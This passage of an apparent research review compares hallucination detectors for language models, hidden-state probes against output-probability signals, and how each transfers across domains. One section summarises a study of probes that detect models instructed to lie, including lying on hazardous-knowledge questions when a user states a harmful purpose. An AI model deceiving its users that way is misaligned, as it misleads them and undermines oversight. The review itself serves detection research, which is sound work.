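To compare inputs fairly, Stacey and colleagues trained the same network separately on hidden states, measures of attention, and token probabilities, then tested it on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. With middle-layer hidden states, the PRR was 0.58 in-distribution, 0.29 in the leave-one-out test and 0.25 after training on a different task. Token probabilities were less effective on their own.

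This is the most direct evidence against the claim that output-side signals are inherently more portable. The classifier that read probabilities did not lose less than the one that read hidden states, so the signals' scale and small number are not enough to make them more portable. MSP, which uses the same token probabilities, averages about 0.4 on these three test sets across the two models. It applies a fixed formula, while the classifier has to learn one from its training data and may learn one that fits only that source.

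Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report a more favourable result for probabilities, though in detecting lies rather than factual errors. They studied how much access an outside auditor needs to detect a model's lies. They trained probes on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive.

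At the lowest level of access, the probes received the text of the question and the reply. The next level added eight numbers, including the mean and minimum log-probability of the reply's tokens, two measures of entropy and the reply's length. Higher levels added hidden states from six depths of the network.

With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie. With access to text and log-probabilities, it reached about 0.90. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, the average with full access fell to 0.67.

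Goyal and colleagues report a separate result for the effect of adding log-probabilities on one of these new kinds. In this kind, a user asks a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge and states a harmful purpose, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it normally gives.

| Information given to the probe | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.530 |
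| Text and log-probabilities | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| Text, log-probabilities and hidden states | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 |

For Llama and Mistral, adding hidden states brought the probe back to roughly the level of guessing. For Qwen, the decline was too small to distinguish from random variation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers depend little on the task, while the hidden states let the probe fit the particular kinds of lies it was trained on.

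The table gives limited support for that explanation. No probe in the experiment read log-probabilities alone, so the middle row also reflects whatever the text contributed. The test is also unusual because the replies are single letters. With one token, the mean and minimum log-probability are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so several of the eight inputs add no information. On the other kinds of lie, probes with full access did better than probes with text alone. For example, when models falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised the AUROC from 0.405 to 0.678 for Mistral and from 0.628 to 0.870 for Qwen.

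More training data sometimes made transfer worse. As the number of training transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000, the average AUROC on new kinds of lie rose slightly from 0.695 to 0.701 and then fell to 0.668 for probes with full access. For probes with text and log-probabilities, it rose by 0.033. One would expect this if hidden states contain real patterns specific to the training domain, because a probe learns such patterns better with more examples.

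Averaged over the levels with hidden states, transfer got worse in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and improved in the other four. The additional transcripts reused a pool of fewer than 500 statements, so the result doesn't count against adding more varied data. Making a probe 25 times as large raised its AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.03 on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer fails because a classifier has enough capacity to overfit.

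These figures don't show how well a factuality detector would work, because the labels cover lies but not factual errors. The training lies also follow an instruction to deceive, so a probe could reach 0.99 partly by detecting traces of that instruction, and it would then be less accurate on uninstructed lies.

### Signals of correct code

Code provides a cleaner change of domain, because the same problem can be solved in several programming languages and tests show whether a solution works. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The models wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct.

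The two targets were whether the program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. The output-side score, called confidence, is the probability of "Yes" for the first target and the probability of the chosen verdict for the second. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict. Detectors were trained on solutions in one language (Python, C++ or Java), and the table gives their average AUROC on that language and on the other two.

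| Prediction | Test language | Qwen, confidence | Qwen, probe | gpt-oss, confidence | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes | same | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| Program passes | new | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Verdict is right | same | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| Verdict is right | new | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |

Confidence scores barely change between the rows, but the design of the experiment almost guarantees this, because only a temperature setting for the probabilities depends on the training language and both averages cover the same three test languages. The detectors' performance in a new language is the comparison that matters. The probe lost 0.09 to 0.17 there and still matched or beat confidence in every case, although its lead in predicting whether Qwen's programs pass was not statistically significant.

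Campos and colleagues found the opposite when they moved detectors between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). Confidence, which needs no training, beat the probe in seven of eight comparisons. For example, a probe trained on BigCodeBench to judge Qwen's verdicts scored 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.669 for confidence. ProbeDrift also found that an untrained score did better when the task changed.

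The study also tested the argument from dimension. The researchers trained a probe on six numbers derived from the hidden state, which they had selected because replacing them with values from another example changed the model's verdict. For Qwen, this small probe scored 0.70 to 0.75 on verdicts in new languages, better than the 0.668 of the probe on the full hidden state. Probes on six randomly chosen directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. Having few inputs is therefore not enough to make a classifier transfer well. (Random directions also discard most of the signal, so the comparison doesn't rule out some benefit from a small number of inputs.)

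Much of the transfer came from recognising hard problems. For program correctness in a new language, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when a detector had to rank a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. For Qwen, confidence did best on this second test. A factuality detector could likewise get a good AUROC by recognising obscure questions, even if it couldn't tell which of two answers to the same question is right.

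### Where output-side signals break down

Confident errors are the most serious weakness of output-side signals. If a model gives one answer in 27 of 30 samples and another in the remaining three, the semantic entropy is 0.33 whichever of the two is correct. MSP has a similar problem, since it is high for any answer the model strongly prefers.

Hidden states can help with some of these errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. This raised accuracy considerably, in some cases by 30 to 40 points, on questions where Mistral-7b-instruct usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. But the probe was trained on the same dataset, so the gain may not carry over to a new domain. Such questions were also hard to identify in advance. Probes used to detect questions on which a model keeps repeating one wrong answer had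 an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which it gives many different answers.

Answer length causes problems whether or not a score corrects for it. In the tests by Stacey and colleagues, perplexity, which averages log-probability over tokens, had a PRR of 0.20 for Gemma on PubMedQA, where MSP had −0.21. On SciQ, however, perplexity scored 0.18 and MSP 0.61. Neither formula is better everywhere, and a developer who uses labelled examples to choose between them has in effect trained a detector, which may be wrong for the next domain.

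A correct answer can also have a low probability because the probability is split among several valid wordings. If a model gives "Mark Twain" a probability of 0.50 and "Samuel Clemens" 0.45, it assigns 0.95 to the same author, but the MSP is only 0.50. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the correct answer is a single letter. The same MSP can therefore indicate near-certainty in one format and doubt in another, which undermines the argument that probabilities share one scale.

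Semantic entropy is designed to solve this problem, but it scored lower than MSP on the short answers in ProbeDrift, averaging 0.51 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for MSP. When answers are only two words long, there may be too few alternative wordings for grouping them by meaning to help.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This can lead the model to assign high probability to a favoured style of answer whether or not the content is correct. Stacey and colleagues compared MSP with probes on the base versions of Llama and Gemma, so MSP may be weaker or stronger in the assistants that most people use.

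The prompt may also affect how informative a model's confidence is. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but Campos and colleagues made it give its verdict immediately. Its confidence then predicted whether the verdict was right barely better than guessing (0.54), while a probe on its hidden state reached 0.77 in the same language. Confidence was more predictive (0.64) for Qwen3-Coder, which normally answers without reasoning first. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the reasoning.

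### When the claim holds

Output-side signals have the strongest case when answers are a few words long, the task or format is changing, and there are no labelled examples from a similar source. Under those conditions, MSP is a better choice than a probe trained on data from another source. The evidence comes mainly from two base models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Results for code also favour output-side signals when the benchmark changes.

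A probe may still outperform output-side signals if the new domain is close to the old one, as it did for code in a new language and for some pairs of factual datasets. For long answers, there is little reason to trust either MSP or a probe trained on data from another source.

There is little evidence that classifiers trained on output features transfer better than those trained on activations. In the only direct comparison on factual questions and answers, classifiers using token probabilities did worse than those using hidden states, and the evidence in favor of output features comes from a single kind of lie. A developer who adds log-probabilities to a trained detector should expect to test its transfer as carefully as any other probe's.

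## Which changes to a trained detector help it transfer?

Reading a middle layer instead of the last one and averaging over the tokens of the answer both help, and they add almost no computation. They matter far more in a new domain than in the training domain. Researchers report larger gains from removing the question's content from the hidden state and from tracking a probe's scores through a follow-up conversation, but each result comes from a single study. Adding output-side signals usually helps a little. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness probably doesn't help. The evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short answers.

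### Where the probe reads

Stacey and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in SAPLMA and retrained the probe after each change. The table gives the average PRR for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| What the probe reads | Trained on the test source | Leave-one-out | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
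| Last layer, average over answer tokens | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | about 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Middle layer, average over prompt and answer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Middle layers transferred better than the last layers. The difference between them was 0.06 on the training source but 0.30 when the task changed, so a developer who tested only on the training source would underestimate how much the choice of layer matters. Early layers also transferred badly. The pattern held for five of the six language models tested, but Qwen-2.5-3B did better with later layers, so it is worth testing several layers on the model in question.

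The size of the layer effect depends on the random seed. For Llama on SciQ, after training on a different task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 and the last-layer probe −0.33 with the seed used for the main results, a gap of 0.68. Averaged over five seeds, the scores were 0.29 and −0.02, and the gap of 0.31 is still large.

Detectors often use the hidden state at the last token of the answer, and SAPLMA originally used the last token of each statement. In the table, the last token does as well as the average over the answer when the task stays the same, but worse when the task changes. This is plausibly because the hidden state at the last token partly reflects how answers end in the training data, for example with a full stop or an option letter, and averaging dilutes this. Including the prompt in the average lowered the score in every setting.

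Another option is to read every layer. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compress each layer's hidden state to 128 numbers and feed the layers, in order, to a small transformer that learns how much weight to give each one. They tested this detector on five models with 20 pairs of training and test sets drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three kinds of Wikidata fact. Compared with a probe on whichever single layer had done best in the training domain, the detector scored 1.3% to 3.6% higher for four models and 1.6% lower for the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B. Some transfers were still poor. With Llama-7B, the detector trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of only 0.574 on questions about which country a city is in.

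A probe's network affects transfer less than its input does. Stacey and colleagues added and removed layers in SAPLMA's network with little effect on transfer, although linear probes were sometimes less robust.

### What counts as a correct answer in training

Most of the ProbeDrift probes were trained on AlignScore's ratings of the answers. Stacey and colleagues also trained SAPLMA on a language model's judgments, then used AlignScore to evaluate both versions on Llama's answers.

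| Training labels | Answers | Trained on the test source | Leave-one-out | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | short | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Judge | short | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| AlignScore | long | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Judge | long | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

Training on the judge's labels slightly improved transfer for short answers, even though AlignScore did the grading. For long answers, the probe trained on the judge's labels scored below zero even on the source it was trained on. That test involved no change of domain, so AlignScore's scores must conflict with the judge's labels about which long answers are good.

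Probes for long answers appear more robust when the judge supplies both the training labels and the grades. This could mean that the judge is the more accurate grader, or that the probe has learned the judge's preferences, which stay the same in every domain. One result supports the first explanation. In the leave-one-out test on PubMedQA, a probe trained only on AlignScore labels, which could not have learned the judge's preferences, scored 0.04 when AlignScore graded the answers and 0.32 when the judge did. But after training on a different task, the probe scored lower with the judge's grades (0.06) than with AlignScore's (0.19).

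The check against human opinion is too small to settle the matter. On XSum news summaries, the judge's agreement with one researcher's choices was 0.52 and AlignScore's was 0.32, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.30 to 0.74 and 0.04 to 0.56). PubMedQA had no such check. For long answers, a developer should therefore compare the labels with human verdicts before trying to improve the probe, because a low transfer score may be due to grading errors.

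### Adding output-side signals to hidden states

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, combined hidden states with summaries of the model's output probabilities, which they call data-agnostic features. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short free-text answers, they used the mean and maximum across tokens of both the negative log-probability and the entropy.

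Their detector was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its input was a middle-layer hidden state (4,096 numbers) at the last answer token, with or without the four or five extra features. They trained it on one or two datasets and tested it on another with the same answer format. Across six datasets and two language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, this made 36 comparisons.

Accuracy rose in 33 of the 36 cases and AUROC in 32. Including the cases where it fell, AUROC rose by an average of about 0.05 for free-text answers and 0.015 for multiple choice. In one of the best results, a detector for Llama 2 trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, went from 0.669 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. A hidden-state detector trained on TriviaQA itself scored 0.796, so the four extra numbers closed most of the gap.

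AUROC fell in four cases, all with Llama 2 and all involving SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Ha and Vo attribute these failures to the forest giving the output features too little weight compared with the hidden state. Using SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that produced it, they found that the output features did not rank highest in the forest trained on SWAG.

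However, three of the four drops in score came from forests trained on other datasets and tested on SWAG. Where Ha and Vo measured weights for those other datasets, the output features ranked at the top. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2's option probabilities carry little information about correctness on SWAG, so a detector that relies on them does worse there. The scores were close to guessing with or without the extra features, at 0.51 to 0.55.

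Ha and Vo also reduced the hidden state to the 300 numbers most correlated with correctness in the training data. They expected the output features to help more when combined with fewer hidden-state numbers. In 24 of the 36 cases, the gain was largest with 300 numbers, smaller with a full layer and smallest with five layers, as they had predicted. The transfer tables don't include a detector trained on the output features alone, so they can't show whether the hidden states still helped at all in the new domain.

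### Falling back on MSP

Stacey and colleagues propose Hybrid Back-Off, which combines SAPLMA with MSP and relies more on MSP the less an answer resembles the training data. A single classifier, by contrast, has to fix the weight of each signal during training.

The method first measures the Mahalanobis distance of the answer's hidden state from the training data. This distance gives more weight to a gap along directions in which the training data vary little. It then ranks the distance among those of the $N$ training examples and divides the rank by $N+1$ to get a number $R$ between 0 and 1. The weight on MSP is

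$$w = \min(R + 0.5,\; 1)$$

and the final uncertainty is

$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{probe}} + w\,u_{\text{MSP}}$$

where $u_{\text{probe}}$ and $u_{\text{MSP}}$ are the answer's ranks among all test answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer lies farther out than 360 of 1,800 training examples. Then $R$ is 0.20, MSP gets a weight of 0.70 and the probe gets 0.30. If the probe ranks the answer at 0.90 and MSP ranks it at 0.40, the result is 0.55.

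Hybrid Back-Off uses MSP alone to score any answer farther out than the median training example. Even among answers from the training source, about half will be scored this way, and the probe's weight will average only about 12.5%. The method is therefore mostly MSP, with a small correction from the probe on familiar answers.

For short answers, the correction helped on the training source, where the method scored 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma, better than either component. In the leave-one-out test, it scored 0.61 for both models, while MSP scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. In the other three out-of-distribution settings, it matched MSP to two decimal places. The method avoids the probe's worst failures, but it doesn't make the probe itself transfer.

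It also inherits MSP's weakness on long answers. On the training source, it scored 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, while SAPLMA alone scored 0.32 for both. Another drawback is that Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, one of the test sets, to choose between two versions of the method. The ranks also require a batch of test answers, so a system that handles one question at a time would need a stored set of answers to rank against.

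### Training a probe on semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. They sampled several answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy of those answers, and trained a probe to predict from a hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. The training data need no reference answers, and at test time the probe needs only one pass through the model. This approach might also help with transfer, because uncertainty, unlike correctness, is a property of the model. They reported that their probes transferred better than probes trained on correctness.

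Later comparisons had the opposite result. Deng and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on five others. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy probes had an average AUROC of 0.528, compared with 0.576 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA also scored higher for the three other models tested.

In the same tests, semantic entropy computed from sampled answers scored 0.670. The probe, which was trained to predict semantic entropy, had only about a sixth of that advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy still helped identify errors in the new domains, but the probe could no longer predict it from the hidden state. A model's uncertainty may be as hard to detect across domains as its correctness.

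The choice of tasks could explain part of the conflict. Kossen and colleagues mainly tested transfer among sets of factual questions, while Deng and colleagues included mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension in many languages. But semantic entropy probes also did badly in Suresh and colleagues' transfer test, which used only factual questions. The cross-layer detector scored 15% to 45% higher than those probes, depending on the language model. It beat a simple correctness probe on the last layer by only 1% to 6%, so the correctness probe must also have done much better than the semantic entropy probes. Suresh and colleagues nonetheless repeat the claim that semantic entropy probes "have been shown to generalise well".

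The layer, the token position and the cut-off between high and low entropy could also affect the result, so resolving the conflict would require varying each separately. In *ICR Probe*, semantic entropy probes lost slightly more performance than SAPLMA in a new domain, which adds to the case against them. Their main advantage is that they can learn from questions without known answers.

### Removing the question from the answer

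The hidden state at the end of an answer also contains information about the question, including its subject. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to remove this information. Let $h_Q$ be the hidden state at the last token of the question and $h_A$ the one at the last token of the answer, both from the same layer. Their method subtracts the part of $h_A$ that points along $h_Q$:

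$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

Suppose, in two dimensions, that $h_Q = (3, 4)$ and $h_A = (5, 5)$. The dot product is 35 and the squared length of $h_Q$ is 25, so the method subtracts 1.4 times $h_Q$, or (4.2, 5.6), from $h_A$. The remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the question vector $h_Q$.

The method then selects layers in which the averages for right and wrong answers are far apart relative to the spread within each group, and skips layers too similar to those already chosen. It selects individual dimensions by the same criterion. A small neural network takes these dimensions as input.

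Yao and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions together, then tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives the AUROC. SINdex is an untrained score that, like semantic entropy, compares ten sampled answers.

| Language model | SAPLMA | Best earlier probe | Question removed | Question removed, trained on BioASQ | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
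| Llama-2-7B | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.814 |

The new detector lost only about 0.02 compared with the version trained on BioASQ, which is a remarkably small loss. SAPLMA lost 0.16 to 0.26. The lead over the best earlier probe was 11 to 19 points. (The 21 points in the paper's abstract are the lead over SAPLMA on Qwen3-14B, where another probe did better than SAPLMA.)

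The projection accounts for only part of the gain. Yao and colleagues repeated the test on the two Qwen models with the same selection procedure but different inputs.

| Input | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, for comparison | 0.553 | 0.636 |
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Question and answer side by side | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer with the question removed | 0.767 | 0.775 |

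Without the projection, a detector using the answer's hidden states scored 0.09 to 0.11 higher than SAPLMA, so the choice of layers and the network account for at least half the improvement. Adding the projection raised the score by 0.106 for the 14B model and 0.052 for the 30B model. For the 30B model, the projection scored only 0.014 higher than placing question and answer side by side. The results come from a single random seed.

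A detector that read only the question scored 0.711 and 0.730. It must have learned to recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong, like the code detectors that recognised hard problems. Some of the transfer to BioASQ may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions.

Yao and colleagues also tested a version that reads both the question's hidden state and the projected answer. It did better when trained on BioASQ (for Qwen3-14B, 0.857 against 0.784) but worse when trained on the other three datasets (0.716 against 0.767). A developer who chose between the two versions by their score in the training domain would pick the one that transfers worse.

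One biomedical test set is limited evidence for a general claim, especially since the task and the short answers stayed much the same. SINdex also beat the new detector on all four models and needs no training, so it is the better option when generating ten samples per question is feasible. The new detector adds only about 2% to answer generation time, which makes it attractive when sampling is too slow.

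### Measuring how the scores change

A probe that is badly calibrated for a new domain may still change its score when the model contradicts itself. Deng and colleagues use this in SpikeScore. They noticed that when a conversation starts from a wrong answer, the model tends to reverse its position more often under follow-up questions, and the probe's score jumps up and down.

They first train SAPLMA on one domain. For each new answer, they continue the conversation with follow-up prompts from a prepared list, keeping all earlier turns in the context. By default, this produces 20 answers, including the original. SAPLMA gives each one a suspicion score $S_k$, and SpikeScore is the largest second difference in absolute value:

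$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

A shorter conversation with the five scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 has second differences of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.5, so its SpikeScore is 1.2. A conversation with the scores 0.70, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.70 has second differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so its SpikeScore is 0.1. SpikeScore ranks the first conversation as the more likely error, even though the second has a much higher average suspicion (0.70 against 0.38).

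SpikeScore is unaffected by two problems that probes often have in a new domain. If a probe rates every answer as too likely to be false by the same amount, the second differences don't change. If it ranks answers in reverse order because every score has been replaced by one minus itself, only the signs of the second differences change, and the formula takes their absolute values.

Deng and colleagues compared SpikeScore with two other detectors designed for transfer, PRISM and ICR Probe. PRISM, introduced by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, asks in the prompt whether the statement is correct, so that the hidden state is more likely to reflect its truth, and then applies a probe. ICR Probe follows changes between layers rather than between turns.

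The six datasets were TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, Belebele (multilingual reading comprehension), CoQA, MATH (competition problems) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems). Each detector was trained on one dataset and scored on the other five, and the table gives the average AUROC over all six choices of training set. Deng and colleagues call this a leave-one-out protocol, but it is harder than the usual leave-one-out test.

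| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.527 |
| SAPLMA | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore uses SAPLMA's outputs, so the rise from 0.576 to 0.786 for Llama-3.1-8B comes entirely from the follow-up conversation. Semantic entropy probes improved even more, from 0.528 to 0.768, when Deng and colleagues used them to score the turns. Perplexity, which needs no training, improved from 0.643 to 0.716. Right and wrong answers seem to differ in the follow-up conversation even without a trained probe, and a trained probe makes the difference clearer.

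SpikeScore's advantage also held for systems that retrieve passages before answering. With Llama-3.1-8B, after training on CoQA without retrieval, it scored 0.795 on TriviaQA with retrieved passages and 0.815 on RAGTruth. ICR Probe scored 0.768 and 0.741, and SAPLMA scored about 0.60 on both.

Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how well SpikeScore separates correct from wrong answers. The proof assumes three patterns that they observed with Llama-3.1-8B on the same six datasets. The average SpikeScore of wrong answers is more than twice that of correct ones, the standard deviation for wrong answers is at most 2.5 times that for correct ones, and the standard deviation for correct answers is at most 20% of their average.

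In the worst case, if correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, wrong answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between a random wrong answer and a random correct one then has mean 1 and variance 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a mean and a variance, gives

$$P(\text{wrong} > \text{correct}) \ge \frac{1}{1 + 0.29} \approx 0.775$$

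The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is guaranteed only in domains where the three regularities hold, and a developer would need labelled answers to check whether they do. The bound also applies to answers pooled from five test sets, not to each set separately. For three of the six training sets, the average AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was below 0.775, with a minimum of 0.745 after training on CommonsenseQA.

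SpikeScore may also miss a popular misconception that the model has learned and defends throughout the conversation, because the scores may stay steady and keep SpikeScore low. Semantic entropy misses the same kind of confident error. A correct answer could also get a high SpikeScore if the model abandons it too easily when questioned.

SpikeScore's main practical drawback is that it needs 19 extra turns after the original answer. In each turn, the model generates a new reply to an ever longer conversation, so checking a two-word answer can take many times as long as producing it. Deng and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around 15 to 20 turns, so the conversation can't be shortened much without losing accuracy. ICR Probe needs no follow-up turns, and SpikeScore's lead over it was 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B but less than 0.01 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B.

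## What data should a detector be trained on?

A developer should usually train a detector on a broad mixture of sources plus a small labelled sample of the model's own answers from the domain where the detector will be used. If the developer has plenty of labels from that domain, training on that domain alone works about as well. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters.

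### What has to match

The Factoscope paper recommends training a historical assistant's detector on historical data, but this addresses only the subject. Training data can also differ from deployment in task, answer length and format, prompt style, the model that wrote the answers, and the standard of correctness. Changes in task and format have tended to reduce detectors' performance more than changes in subject.

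In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of answer length. They trained linear probes to flag made-up entities such as names, dates and citations. Models wrote long answers to fact-seeking prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search labelled each entity as supported or not. Each probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

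In one comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short TriviaQA answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained only on long answers, and adding more short answers didn't close the gap. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. Long answers are therefore the better training source for a detector that has to handle both, although they cost more to label.

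Obeso and colleagues also found an exception to the poor transfer that ProbeDrift reported for long answers. Linear probes trained on a mixture of long and short answers had an AUROC of 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B on long answers to the kinds of prompt used in training. On medical prompts from HealthBench, which were not used in training, the scores were 0.856 and 0.873.

It probably helped that the training prompts already covered many subjects, including some biology, and that the probes judged single entities instead of whole answers. The same automatic checker labelled both the training and test data, so a probe that had learned the checker's mistakes would have scored higher for repeating them.

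### Ready-made statements and the model's own answers

Many early probes learned from template sentences. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's leave-one-out test and got nearly the same accuracy, 83% for Llama 2-7b at layer 16. They suspected that false sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" were too easy, so they wrote new ones with false values that were plausible to the model. They also dropped facts that the model didn't seem to have learned. Accuracy on the new sentences was 74% for probes trained on the old sentences and 77% for probes trained on the new ones.

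The researchers then tested SAPLMA on the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. They asked each question ten times and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. They trained SAPLMA on questions from all but one quiz website and tested it on the remaining one. Its average accuracy was only 59% for Llama 2 at layer 16, and choosing a new threshold didn't help.

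The test behind this low score was unusually hard because the questions were selected so that each supplied about as many right answers as wrong ones. A probe therefore couldn't score better by recognising hard questions, an ability that accounted for much of the transfer in Campos and colleagues' code experiments. Real users ask both easy and hard questions, so a detector would probably score higher in deployment. The score also doesn't measure transfer from template sentences, because these probes were trained on the model's own answers as well.

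In *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained the SAPLMA detector on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, then tested it on Llama 2-7B's answers to questions, which human annotators had graded. Its AUROC was 0.90 on new statements but only 0.69 to 0.76 on answers to three sets of questions. Developers should therefore train detectors on answers that a model generated.

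### Author, prompt and grader

Those answers need not come from the deployed model. Obeso and colleagues trained probes together with small additions to the language model's weights, then tested them on text by other models. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. Han and colleagues found somewhat larger losses on claims by GPT-4o-mini. Reusing another model's labelled answers is therefore reasonable, but the developer has to run them through the deployed model to collect its hidden states.

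Prompt style seems to matter less when the task stays fixed, judging by Simhi and colleagues' trivia experiment. The standard used to judge answers matters more, especially for long answers, where Stacey and colleagues found that transfer scores depended heavily on the grader. Training labels should therefore follow the standard that users or reviewers will apply.

Error rates also differ between domains, which affects the threshold for flagging an answer. *HalluScan* (2026) applied thresholds from one domain to others and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of flags that are correct. Thresholds from domains with many errors scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but 0.06 on commonsense questions. This drop is weak evidence of how well the detectors rank answers, because flagging every answer would score 0.96 on the science questions, where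 93% of answers were wrong, and 0.05 on the commonsense questions, where 2.5% were wrong.

### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would produce a linear probe that works on any task. A linear probe separates right answers from wrong ones with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and used three of the tasks, with eight datasets, for testing: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion.

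A logistic regression probe trained for Llama 2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone, as in several earlier studies, classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged 54.4% on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%. A mass-mean probe trained on the same data fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Fine-tuning the whole language model on TruthfulQA reached only 56.5% on the test datasets, so a more flexible classifier didn't solve the problem.

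In a later test of the same training set, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.76 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. This was the best transfer in the paper, perhaps because the two tasks are similar.

Liu and colleagues next trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets in the other 14 tasks. Their probes use the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They trained a trial probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset, and joined their outputs. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets.

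| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
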